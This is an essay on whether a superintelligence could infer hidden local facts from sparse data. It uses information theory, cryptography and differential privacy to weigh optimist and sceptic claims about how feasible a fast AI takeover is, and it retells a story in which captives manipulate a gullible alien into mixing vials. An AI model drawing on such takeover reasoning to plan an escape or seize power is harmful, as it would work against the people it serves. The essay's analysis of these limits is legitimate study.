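# Whether a superintelligence could infer local conditions from sparse data

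## Local conditions, evidence and the two opposing claims

A local condition is a fact about one place, group or person at one time that cannot be deduced from general laws alone, such as which household in a village keeps the spare key to the pump house. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how many such facts a superintelligence could work out from a distance. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than any human or human organisation but is still bound by the laws of physics and has only the data that reach it. The question matters most for scenarios in which an AI takes power quickly, because a fast takeover would depend on many local facts, including details as small as who holds a key or which bridge is out this week.

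Suppose a distant reasoner has satellite photographs, a census and a library of books about villages, but no document that mentions the key. It can be nearly sure that the pump house has a lock, since pumps are worth stealing, and that a second key exists, since people lose keys. It can guess that the holder lives close by. These inferences rest on general regularities, which are patterns that hold across many cases, such as laws of physics or usual ways of building houses. A reasoner can learn a regularity in one place and use it in another. From data on ten thousand other villages, it could learn how often the nearest household holds the key, but it still couldn't be sure whether that household holds it in this village. Its data on the key are sparse, meaning that observations of the thing in question are few or indirect, however much data it has on other things.

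### The two claims

Optimists about inference hold that people extract very little of the information in their evidence, so a far better reasoner could infer much more about the world from it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently, and that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. More recently, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicted that a superintelligent AI researcher would devise an algorithm that could learn a job from as few examples as a human needs, and perhaps fewer.

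Neither example is a local condition, because general relativity holds everywhere and most of what a worker learns in one job carries over to the same job elsewhere. The claim that a superintelligence could infer local facts, such as where the spare key is, needs a separate argument.

Sceptics hold that existing records do not determine many particular facts, so no amount of reasoning could recover them. Dean W. Ball (2026), a former White House adviser on AI, gives the most direct recent statement of this view in *2023*, an essay named after the year in which Ball formed its ideas. Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but denies that intelligence is the same as knowledge. Ball writes that Aristotle was surely the more intelligent of the two, but that Ball would do better on a biology test. Much knowledge is also missing from the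 internet. Taiwanese law forbids the chipmaker TSMC to publish some of what it knows, and some of the firm's know-how is not held by any single employee.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, reached a similar view by comparing chess with other tasks. Both chess players see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power always make a stronger player. Lee argues that most important tasks require knowledge held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2026), in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, likewise says that shops and kitchens involve hidden knowledge, unlike chess and mathematics. The company builds tools that customers use to train models on their own knowledge, so it has a commercial interest in that knowledge staying with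 them.

Ball concludes that an AI which tried to take over the world would fail, partly because it would have to find out things that people deliberately hide. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *What if superintelligence is just weak*, objects that a takeover doesn't require omniscience, only an AI that is better than its human opponents. This disagreement is about how much an AI would need to know, which is a separate question from whether it could get that knowledge by reasoning. On the second question, the sceptics' examples prove less than they may seem to. They show that a great deal is missing from public records, but some of it could be inferred from other evidence. For example, the key-holder's name may not appear in any document, but the household's daily walk may wear a path to the pump-house door that shows where the key-holder lives.

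### Hayek's distinction

Ball, Lee and Thinking Machines all appeal to *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). Hayek was arguing against central planning, the direction of a whole economy under one unified plan, and began by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. The first is scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, and Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best of it. The second is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's everyday examples include knowing about a machine that stands idle part of the time, a surplus stock that could be used when supplies are interrupted, or a tramp steamer with a half-empty hold. The shipper who knows about the steamer has an advantage over everyone else, including experts, and others benefit from that knowledge only if the shipper makes the decisions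 that depend on it or takes an active part in them.

Hayek claims that knowledge of local conditions exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people, and is never "given" to a single mind that could work out what follows from the whole. He also argues that a planner cannot get it from statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Much of this knowledge is also short-lived. On Hayek's account, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day in light of circumstances that nobody knew the day before.

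Hayek grants that a single mind with all the dispersed information could conceivably find the solution that a market finds through prices. His planner works from reports and statistics, so he does not consider a reasoner that reconstructs facts nobody has reported to it. The essay therefore supports the sceptics on where local knowledge is held, but it leaves open how much of that knowledge an outsider could infer from what they can observe.

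Prices are among those things, and Hayek's own example partly supports each side. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Anyone who looks up the price learns something about a distant event, but the price leaves out nearly everything else about it, and an observer who has only the price cannot tell the two causes apart. This is a small case of underdetermination, in which different states of the world fit the same evidence. Acemoglu (2023) has suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument about planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that it has, because AI can turn more local knowledge into records that a central office can use.

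### Why a fact may be missing from the data

A local fact may be missing from the data because nobody recorded it, or because it did not yet exist when the data were collected. *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay on Hayek and AI, distinguishes these two cases. It also discusses "tacit" knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. That kind of knowledge is a matter of skill and is outside the scope of the present question.

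The spare key is an example of an unrecorded fact, as is the poor drainage in the southeast corner of a field, which the farmer in the Cosmos Institute essay knows about. Because such facts are already true, they may have left traces. The wet corner, for instance, may show as a dark patch in a photograph taken in spring. A reasoner can infer the fact from these traces as well as from its causes, such as the slope of the land and the type of soil. How much it can infer depends on what traces there are.

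A fact that does not yet exist can be inferred only from its causes. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that the product partly created the demand, so no data on what consumers said they wanted could have revealed it beforehand. This is persuasive about the surveys, but the institute also reports that Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, and had sensed a market. There was enough evidence for a good guess about demand that did not yet exist, even if not enough for certainty.

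Physics sets firmer limits on some forecasts. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their case on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. They estimate that weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which a location's historical averages are more reliable. Because the uncertainties grow exponentially, improving the initial measurements extends the forecast only logarithmically. If the error doubles every day, halving the initial error adds one day. In Ball's main example, also a forecast, a superintelligence is shown a map of a dry planet that is about to acquire rain. Ball argues that it could not say exactly where the rivers and lakes will lie fifty years later.

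These arguments are strong where they apply, but they do not apply to the spare key, which is in somebody's drawer today. To show that a superintelligence could not infer who has the key, a sceptic has to show that there is too little evidence available, which requires a way to measure evidence.

### Bayes' rule, bits and entropy

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Suppose the village has sixteen households and the reasoner starts with no idea which one holds the key. It gives each household a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. The probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the data at hand are its prior.

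Trees hide most of the village from the satellite. One house stands in plain view, and the photograph shows a worn footpath from its door to the pump house. Suppose that a household with the key wears such a path in 80% of cases, and a household without it in 20%. Bayes' rule takes each possibility, multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For the house in view:

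P(key here | path) = (1/16 × 0.8) / (1/16 × 0.8 + 15/16 × 0.2) = 4/19 ≈ 21%

This is the posterior, the probability after updating on the data with Bayes' rule. Each of the other fifteen households drops from 1/16 to 1/19, or about 5%. The footpath more than triples the probability that the house in view holds the key, but a reasoner that named this house would still be wrong nearly four times in five.

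The unit for measuring such progress is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. To find one household among sixteen equally likely ones takes four bits, because each well-chosen question halves the field, from sixteen to eight, then to four, two and one. Entropy extends the count to cases where the possibilities are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to settle an uncertain quantity, and the formula is

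H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Before the photograph the entropy of the key's whereabouts is 4 bits. With one household at 4/19 and fifteen at 1/19 it comes to about 3.83. The photograph may fill millions of bits on a disk, and it has reduced the uncertainty about the key by 0.17.

Both sides accept this arithmetic. Yudkowsky states that a reasoner cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. The optimists argue that this limit is far above anything people achieve. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, written by a critic, gives an example where the limit is zero. The writer mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female, and points out that no conceivable intelligence could tell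 the sex of the third from that statement. If the two sexes are equally likely, the answer is one bit of information, and the statement contains none of it. The writer adds that family photographs on a Facebook page might settle the matter at once. The photographs would help by supplying data that the statement lacks.

### Three questions

The dispute about local conditions comes down to three questions, and the footpath can serve for all of them.

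Given the sixteen equally likely possibilities and the assumed habits of villagers, seeing the path gives any reasoner 0.17 bits of information about the fact. Greater intelligence does not raise that figure. It could rise only if the photograph held another clue or the reasoner had other data.

Some reasoners extract more of that information than others. Someone leafing through hundreds of photographs may miss the path and learn nothing, while a more careful reasoner sees the path and perhaps also a toolbox by the door that nobody else thought to connect with the pump.

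The conclusion depends on the reasoner's prior. Suppose the reasoner knows that the house in view is the nearest to the pump, and has learned from other villages that the nearest household holds the key one time in four. The same footpath in the photograph then raises the probability from 25% to 57%, compared with 21% for a reasoner that started with sixteen equal chances. The difference comes from regularities learned elsewhere, which help only to the extent that this village resembles the others.

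Writers on both sides tend to answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Yudkowsky's remark about Einstein is about how much a reasoner can extract from data, and it would be true even if no photograph on Earth contained a clue to the key. Ball's TSMC example is about what the public data contain, and it does not settle how close a reasoner could come to the firm's methods if it had studied every other chip factory in the world.

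## The argument that a superintelligence would need very little data

Yudkowsky made his case for inference from very little data mainly through a short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change one at a time, about one a second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars lie all over the galaxy, yet the changes reach Earth evenly spaced, so something must have timed them for Earth. People record the changes as binary digits and try to work out what the sequence is.

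They first notice statistical patterns. Neighbouring blocks of 32 digits nearly match, and the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 digits, which suggests a grid with 512 blocks in each row. The flickering stops after 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. That is less data than many photographs contain, and it takes about seven weeks to arrive.

After years of analysis, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple rule applied repeatedly to the cells of a grid. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and score the students' models on the remaining 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what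 the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid contains the first information about acceleration and leads to a major revision of their physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

### The premises

Without the story, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a limit to what anyone can infer from given data, but it lies far above what people infer in practice.
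2. The laws of physics are short to write down, and mathematicians may develop the mathematics for them before physicists need it, as Riemann did with the curved geometries that Einstein later used.
3. A superintelligence would come much closer to the limit than people do.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would think of the true laws after seeing very little.

The first premise refers to the limit from the previous section on how much probability a single bit can be expected to remove. Yudkowsky adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. He complains that people who hear that a limit exists assume it is close to what they are used to. The power of a supernova is also limited, he writes, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from one. His standard for the limit is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that weighs every computable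 hypothesis by its simplicity. He says that even the brilliant civilisation in the story comes nowhere near that standard.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right hypothesis out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 27 halvings bring a hundred million down to less than one. A weaker test, which a false hypothesis passes one time in a million, provides about 20 bits and would leave a hundred candidates. For illustration, he supposes that general relativity is a 29.3-bit hypothesis. A single webcam frame can contain millions of bits, which is more than enough by raw count, but the only bits that help are those that would have differed if another hypothesis were true, and the raw count does not show how many of those there are.

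The story cannot support the first premise, since its author chose what the grids would contain. The actual evidence for the premise is how Einstein developed general relativity. According to Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein had almost no experimental data that pointed to a new theory of gravity. The exception was an oddity in the orbit of Mercury, which, as far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used only to check the finished theory. He started from the principle that nobody inside a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote down the simplest theory that satisfied this principle and agreed with the laws physicists already had.

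Yudkowsky counts Einstein's reasoning as reasoning from data, because Einstein used other laws of physics to predict what a new one would look like. That is a fair description, and Einstein shows how much a reasoner can get from evidence about other things. But the laws he started from were based on centuries of experiments, so he is a poor example of reasoning from little evidence. Yudkowsky also warns that people remember whoever reached the truth on the least evidence, and that many other attempts at armchair reasoning failed.

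### Considering a theory and inferring it

Yudkowsky's sentence about the apple is more careful than many retellings of it. He writes that by the third frame, general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory. This could mean that the superintelligence would be weighing the theory among other hypotheses, or that it would have inferred the theory with enough confidence to use it.

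Bayes' rule shows how different these claims are. To compare two theories, a reasoner multiplies the ratio of their priors by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the data:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = P(Einstein) / P(Newton) × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)

For an apple falling in front of a webcam, the last fraction is almost exactly 1, because the two theories' predictions differ by far less than the camera can measure. A reasoner that began by thinking general relativity a thousand times less probable than Newton's theory will still think so after a million frames. The frames can make both theories more probable at the expense of theories that predict hovering apples, but the probability of general relativity relative to Newton's theory comes entirely from the prior.

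If considering a theory only means having it on a list, the claim is trivial, since a machine that can list a hundred million hypotheses could include the right one without seeing an apple. "Direct consideration" suggests a short list, which is much harder to get onto because, as *Einstein's Arrogance* itself argues, most of the evidence needed to be confident of a hypothesis is needed just to single it out for attention. Anyone who says that three frames would put general relativity on a short list therefore has to show that the frames, or the prior, supply nearly all of the information this requires.

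### What three frames leave open

The fullest criticism of the apple sentence is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal chooses the stronger reading, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations and that what matters is whether the frames yield knowledge someone could act on. titotal grants that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. From two images in which the apple has turned slightly, a superintelligence could guess that a solid object is moving in three dimensions, and a third image would let it think about acceleration.

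titotal argues that the returns fall off quickly after that, because frames of the same scene mostly repeat one another. A reasoner who assumes that the apple accelerates steadily has to find its starting height, starting speed and acceleration. Three frames give three heights, which is just enough to calculate those numbers but leaves nothing to test the assumption. The fourth frame is the first that could show the assumption is wrong. Once twenty frames have fit the assumption, the twenty-first adds little. titotal compares this with a 400-megapixel camera that has its lens cap on, which records many more pixels than a toy camera but no more information.

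Even a perfectly measured acceleration has many possible causes. The camera might be in a spaceship whose engines are running, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation assumes more than these do. It requires a body outside the picture some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. The frames also cannot show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Over a fall of one metre near the Earth's surface, the pull changes by about three parts in ten million, which no webcam would register. The frames therefore underdetermine the laws of nature, just as a rise in the price of tin underdetermines which of two possible causes produced it.

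titotal's spaceship has an odd place in this debate. That a room under steady acceleration is indistinguishable from a room at rest in a gravitational field is the very thought from which Einstein set out. An observation that cannot decide between two explanations may still suggest a theory in which they are the same. This helps Yudkowsky on the weaker reading of his sentence, though not on the stronger one, because somebody still has to find out whether the theory is true.

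The direct way to test Newton's law would be to see two apples attract each other. titotal calculates the force between two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and the figures need a correction. Newton's formula gives

F = G m₁ m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

titotal rounds this to 2 × 10⁻¹² and gives the same number for the acceleration. But the acceleration is the force divided by the mass of one apple, 0.1 kg, so it is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times titotal's figure. Left alone in a vacuum, the apples would meet after roughly thirty hours, where titotal has five days. The objection survives the correction easily. In ten seconds each apple would move just over a millionth of a millimetre, and by titotal's estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction.

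More video would not necessarily solve the problem, because two apples side by side change the airflow between them, which might push them together as gravity would. Physicists built apparatus to deal with such confusions. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Yudkowsky's other example, a bent blade of grass, has the same problem. How far a blade droops depends on its weight and stiffness as well as on gravity, and a picture does not show these separately.

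Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's requires even finer measurements. titotal cites the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and says it differs from the Newtonian prediction by 38 arcseconds a century. The usual figure is about 43, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers needed telescopes and long records to find a difference this small. The other classic test, measuring the 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight near the Sun, required special photography during an eclipse.

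titotal's last objection is a trick played on the reader. The essay opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that has only images cannot exclude the possibility that its whole world is a simulation of this kind, and whoever programs a falling apple has no reason to include general relativity. This is decisive against certainty. It has less force against a reasoner that keeps simulation as one hypothesis among many and asks which laws would hold if the images are real.

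### The case for richer images and shorter laws

Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that titotal leaves out most of the evidence in a real photograph, which records far more than the path of an apple. Shadows show where the light comes from, the lens distorts straight edges and leaves coloured fringes in characteristic ways, and the background holds other objects at other distances. One reader adds that apples and grass are also evidence, since living things depend on chemistry that a purely Newtonian world could not support.

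This is partly right, because a careful reasoner would certainly learn more from a real photograph than from a list of the apple's positions. But titotal had already answered the suggestion about coloured fringes. A webcam measures light through three coloured filters, so the reasoner would have to reconstruct the spectrum from three numbers per pixel. It would then have to discover that a glowing body's spectrum depends on temperature, without already having the concept of temperature. The earlier reply also applies to the argument from chemistry, because titotal's artificial apple needed no chemistry.

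The other main reply concerns the prior. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

If general relativity is about as simple as Newton's law, a reasoner that favours simple theories should take both seriously, however the apple moves. titotal objects that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols and that a programmer would find it far easier to simulate. A commenter replies that ease of simulation is irrelevant, because a programmer who rounds off positions to fit them into memory need not believe that space is made of small steps. The commenter also suspects that Newton's law looks shorter only because people treat flat space as given and count the definition of curved space as an extra.

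The commenter is right about simulation, but the comparison of lengths remains unsettled, because each symbol in the field equations stands for a lot of geometry that a reasoner would first have to define. A short law also doesn't guarantee a short explanation of a photograph, because the explanation has to specify the camera, the planet and the apple as well.

titotal concedes that no real AI would be as deprived as the one in the thought experiment. An AI trained on human writing would already know general relativity, along with the experiments that support it. The thought experiment therefore tests how far reasoning could replace experiment in principle. It is a poor guide to which facts a real superintelligence would lack.

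### Messages made for the purpose

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong, inspired by Yudkowsky's story, tested how well ordinary human intelligence copes with unexplained data by posting a binary file and challenging the forum to describe the process that had produced it. The file held 2,095 numbers, or about 134,000 bits. A short program had started with a list of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and extended it by reading two neighbouring numbers, x and y, at a time. If either had an absolute value greater than 2, the program added x/2 to the end of the list and moved on one place. Otherwise it added xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moved on two. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 produced 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

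Forum participants were told nothing about the rule that generated the file. They had two weeks to work it out and did so in two days. One recognised that each group of 64 bits was a number in the standard format computers use for decimals. Others noticed that numbers often came with their negatives. The winner saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, tried sums and products, and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

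The contest's author counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a familiar format, the rule could have been more complicated, and the file contained every step of the process from the beginning, whereas real-world measurements capture only a few effects of a much larger system. The author also noted that anyone could easily make such a puzzle nearly impossible by posting the output of a cryptographic random-number generator. Such a generator can also be a short program, and a long enough output would in principle identify the program and its key, but finding them would take too much computation. A short rule and plentiful data therefore do not guarantee that anyone can infer the rule.

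A follow-up, *Challenge*, was a partial step in that direction. The program that generated its file was about as short as the first solution and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Its author expected nobody to solve it, and said it was partly meant to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. The discussion contained no solution as of May 2024, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. It is unknown whether a superintelligence could solve it.

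Another exercise on the forum dealt more directly with what an image contains. A member who doubted that people could decode arbitrary files posted more than a megabyte of data in the style of an alien sensor's output, with an unusual number of bits per value and added random noise. A participant worked out the layout and recovered a recognisable photograph of a bismuth crystal. An optimist had earlier predicted that the best way to compress such a file would be to model the scene and then render it, but the participant's method described the file format and the noise, and contained no useful model of the crystal. The best compressed version took up about 712,000 bytes. Noise accounted for some 465,000 of these, or nearly two thirds, which supports titotal's point that raw bit counts can be very misleading. However, the noise was artificial, and a stronger reasoner might have found a better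 model of the rest.

Astronomers have run larger trials. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, describes posting an invented message of 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which match the message's layout of seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first pages set out the page frame, binary counting and a list of primes, and the later ones are pictures. The first solutions arrived the next day, and within about a month Heller had 66 correct ones, about half of them found without help from public discussions. Heller acknowledges that the test was not truly blind, because sender and solvers belonged to the same connected civilisation.

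Solvers of Heller's message could even work out the height of the imaginary aliens, which is a particular fact rather than a law of nature. The picture of the alien came with the number 6.048 × 10³⁴, in a unit of length built from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. That unit is about 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall. The solvers needed general physics to interpret the number, but they could learn the height only because the sender had included it.

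The most elaborate trial was an art project, A Sign in Space. In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth an invented alien signal. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), an online community of about 5,000 people needed ten days to extract the message from the radio data and another year to decode it. The message was an 8.2-kilobyte image of dots in five clusters. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* reports that people's guesses included a star map, Morse code and molecules, and that one volunteer found it hard to tell patterns in the image from patterns in his own mind.

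Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli found the solution in June 2024. Daniela de Paulis explains in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that they followed instructions in the message's header and treated the dots as a cellular automaton. After 6,625 steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame. Blocks of one, six, seven and eight pixels stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, matching their atomic numbers. The solvers had the necessary data for almost the whole year but lacked the right idea. A better reasoner might have had it in an afternoon, as the optimists would expect.

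The designers confirmed the amino acids, but KVIA, a television station in Texas, reported that the community could not agree on what they represent. De Paulis, the artist who conceived the project, told the Green Bank Observatory, one of its partners, that she had wanted to encourage several interpretations. There may therefore be no single answer to find, so the disagreement doesn't prove that meaning can't be inferred. Still, the image can show which molecules the senders drew without showing why they drew them, and only further evidence about the senders could narrow down the reasons.

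### From laws to local conditions

All of this concerns laws, or rules that somebody applied consistently. Laws are unusually well suited to inference from sparse data because they are few, short, and hold everywhere. An apple falling in one village is evidence about how apples fall in every other village. A mistaken law also makes false predictions in many places, where someone may notice the mistake.

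A film of an apple falling in a village contains no information about which household has the spare key to the pump house, because the apple falls the same way whichever household has it. Even a superintelligence couldn't infer who has the key from the film.

Finding the keys in a thousand villages, at four bits a village, takes only four thousand bits, a thousandth of what the first grid in the story contained. The difficulty is that those bits must come from evidence connected with those particular villages. A reasoner that has learned general relativity can use it in all thousand, but after finding the key in one village it still has to find the other 999.

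Yudkowsky's story reflects this difference. People work out the physics of the senders' world from the grids, but they still cannot act in it. They learn more about the aliens by watching them, and after a very long time the aliens explain how to signal back. The people then study the aliens' psychology in conversation, persuade them to grant access to their internet, work out its protocols and read their scientific papers. They find a gullible alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post only after they have done all this. They are very quick by the aliens' clock, but they get the local facts the plan depends on by gathering new data.

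## How much a body of data can tell any reasoner

Seeing the footpath lowered the entropy of the key's whereabouts from 4 bits to 3.83, but the photograph might have shown a door with no path. To find out what a source of data is worth before anyone looks at it, one has to average over everything it might show. The result is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another. For a fact X and data Y,

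I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of the fact before the reasoner sees the data, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains afterwards.

In the village, the photograph shows a path about 24% of the time (1/16 × 0.8 + 15/16 × 0.2), and seeing one removes 0.17 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise, the absence of a path counts slightly against the house in view and removes about 0.04 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.24 × 0.17 + 0.76 × 0.04, or about 0.07 bits of the 4 needed.

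### Computation cannot add information

Let Z be anything that a reasoner produces from the records Y alone, such as a sharpened photograph, a statistical model or a thousand-page report. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The theorem means that no computation on the data can add information about the world that the data lack. If two states of the world would leave the same records, any procedure applied to those records gives the same results in both. The theorem assumes nothing about how clever the procedure is, so it holds for a superintelligence. An ideal reasoner would lose none of the information in the data, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. A clerk who summarises the photograph and leaves out the path loses all the information the photograph held about the key.

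The limit applies to what a reasoner can infer from Y alone, so Y must include all the reasoner's information connected with the fact, including what it has learned from ten thousand other villages. If the reasoner then looks up a telephone directory or sends a drone, it has new data and the limit rises.

Mutual information also includes every real statistical connection, noticed or not, so nobody can work out the limit from just the clues people already know how to use.

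### From missing bits to wrong guesses

Robert Fano, an information theorist at MIT, found in the early 1950s how often a reasoner must guess wrong when some of the information is missing. If a fact has n possible values and e is the probability that the reasoner's guess is wrong, then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the guess is wrong, which is never more than 1 bit. The right-hand side is the most that somebody would have to tell the reasoner, on average, to settle the matter. They would first say whether the guess was wrong and, if so, which of the other n − 1 values was right. That cannot come to less than the uncertainty that the data left. Replacing h(e) by 1 and n − 1 by n gives a simpler version:

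e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ n

Suppose that one of a town's 1,024 households has the key and that each is equally likely to have it. Identifying that household takes 10 bits of information. If the records provide 4 of those bits, 6 remain, and any reasoner will pick the wrong household at least (6 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time.

A reasoner may err much more often than the 50% minimum. If the records always narrow the search to 64 equally likely households, 6 bits of uncertainty remain and a single guess is wrong 63 times in 64, or 98% of the time. The error rate falls to 50% only if the records leave one household with half the probability and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023. The records could also provide an average of 4 bits if a register identified the household in 40% of towns and was missing in the others. A reasoner with that register would be wrong about 60% of the time,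 but would know in which towns it was guessing.

### A message that no intelligence can read

Cryptography provides the clearest case of a hard limit on what data can reveal. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how safe a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He defined perfect secrecy as the case in which intercepting the cryptogram does not change the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages.

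His smallest example has only two messages, "yes" and "no". Under key A the sender transmits 0 for yes and 1 for no, and under key B the reverse. Sender and receiver choose the key in advance by tossing a coin in private. For an eavesdropper who intercepts a 0, Bayes' rule gives

P(yes | 0) = P(yes) × ½ / (P(yes) × ½ + P(no) × ½) = P(yes)

The one-time pad applies the same idea to long messages. It shifts each letter by its own random amount, and the sender and receiver use the list of shifts, called the key, only once. A five-letter cryptogram could stand for NORTH, SOUTH or any other five letters, with exactly one key for each. A superintelligence that tried every key would get only a list of all 11,881,376 possible five-letter strings, and the cryptogram would give it no reason to prefer one to another.

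Shannon also proved that no shorter key can give perfect secrecy. Under any one key, different messages must produce different cryptograms so that the receiver can tell them apart, which means there are at least as many cryptograms as messages. For perfect secrecy, every message must be able to produce every one of these cryptograms, because otherwise an interception would rule some messages out. Each message then needs a different key for each cryptogram, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

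The proof covers only the cryptogram. An eavesdropper who was already 95% sure that the message was "yes" remains 95% sure after intercepting it. The eavesdropper does learn that somebody sent a message, unless the sender transmits blanks when there is nothing to say, as Shannon suggests. Other evidence might also reveal the message, such as a copy of the key or the receiver setting off northwards the next morning.

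Most ciphers reuse a short key, which offers a different kind of protection. In a Caesar cipher the sender shifts every letter by the same secret number of places, so there are only 26 keys. Shannon opened a book at random, took the text "creases to" and calculated the probability an enemy would assign to the correct reading after intercepting each letter. It was 3% after one letter, 4% after two, 11% after three, 37% after four and practically 100% after five.

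A cipher that replaces each letter according to a scrambled alphabet has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so finding the right one takes 88 bits. English is so redundant that each intercepted letter supplies about 2.3 bits towards this. After roughly 88/2.3 ≈ 38 letters, only one sensible reading should be left. (Shannon's own estimate is about 30, because he takes the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20, when it is 26.6.)

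Beyond that length, the cryptogram contains all the information needed to solve it, and only the work of finding the solution protects the message. The same is true of most modern encryption, where a key of a few hundred bits may protect gigabytes of traffic. A superintelligence might find a faster attack on such a cipher, but no attack can break a properly used one-time pad. Ball's argument that people deliberately hide things from an AI therefore depends a good deal on how they hide them.

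### Statistics that protect individuals

Aggregate statistics hide local facts less well than Hayek supposed. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, imagine someone who asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both counts may be in the thousands, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

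Differential privacy is a mathematical promise designed to withstand such attacks. As Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it, a randomised procedure K for publishing results is ε-differentially private if

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs. The publisher chooses ε. When it is small, any given output is almost as likely with a person's record as without it.

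A simple version needs only a coin. Suppose an interviewer asks a household whether it holds the spare key. The household tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the household tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A household with the key then says yes three times in four, and one without it says yes one time in four. A "yes" triples the odds that this household has the key, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. In the village of sixteen, the odds rise from 1:15 to 3:15, or a probability of 17%. More intelligence would not improve on that figure, because the answer doesn't reveal how the coins fell. But over thousands of interviews, the effect of the coins averages out, and the interviewer can accurately estimate what share of households hold a key.

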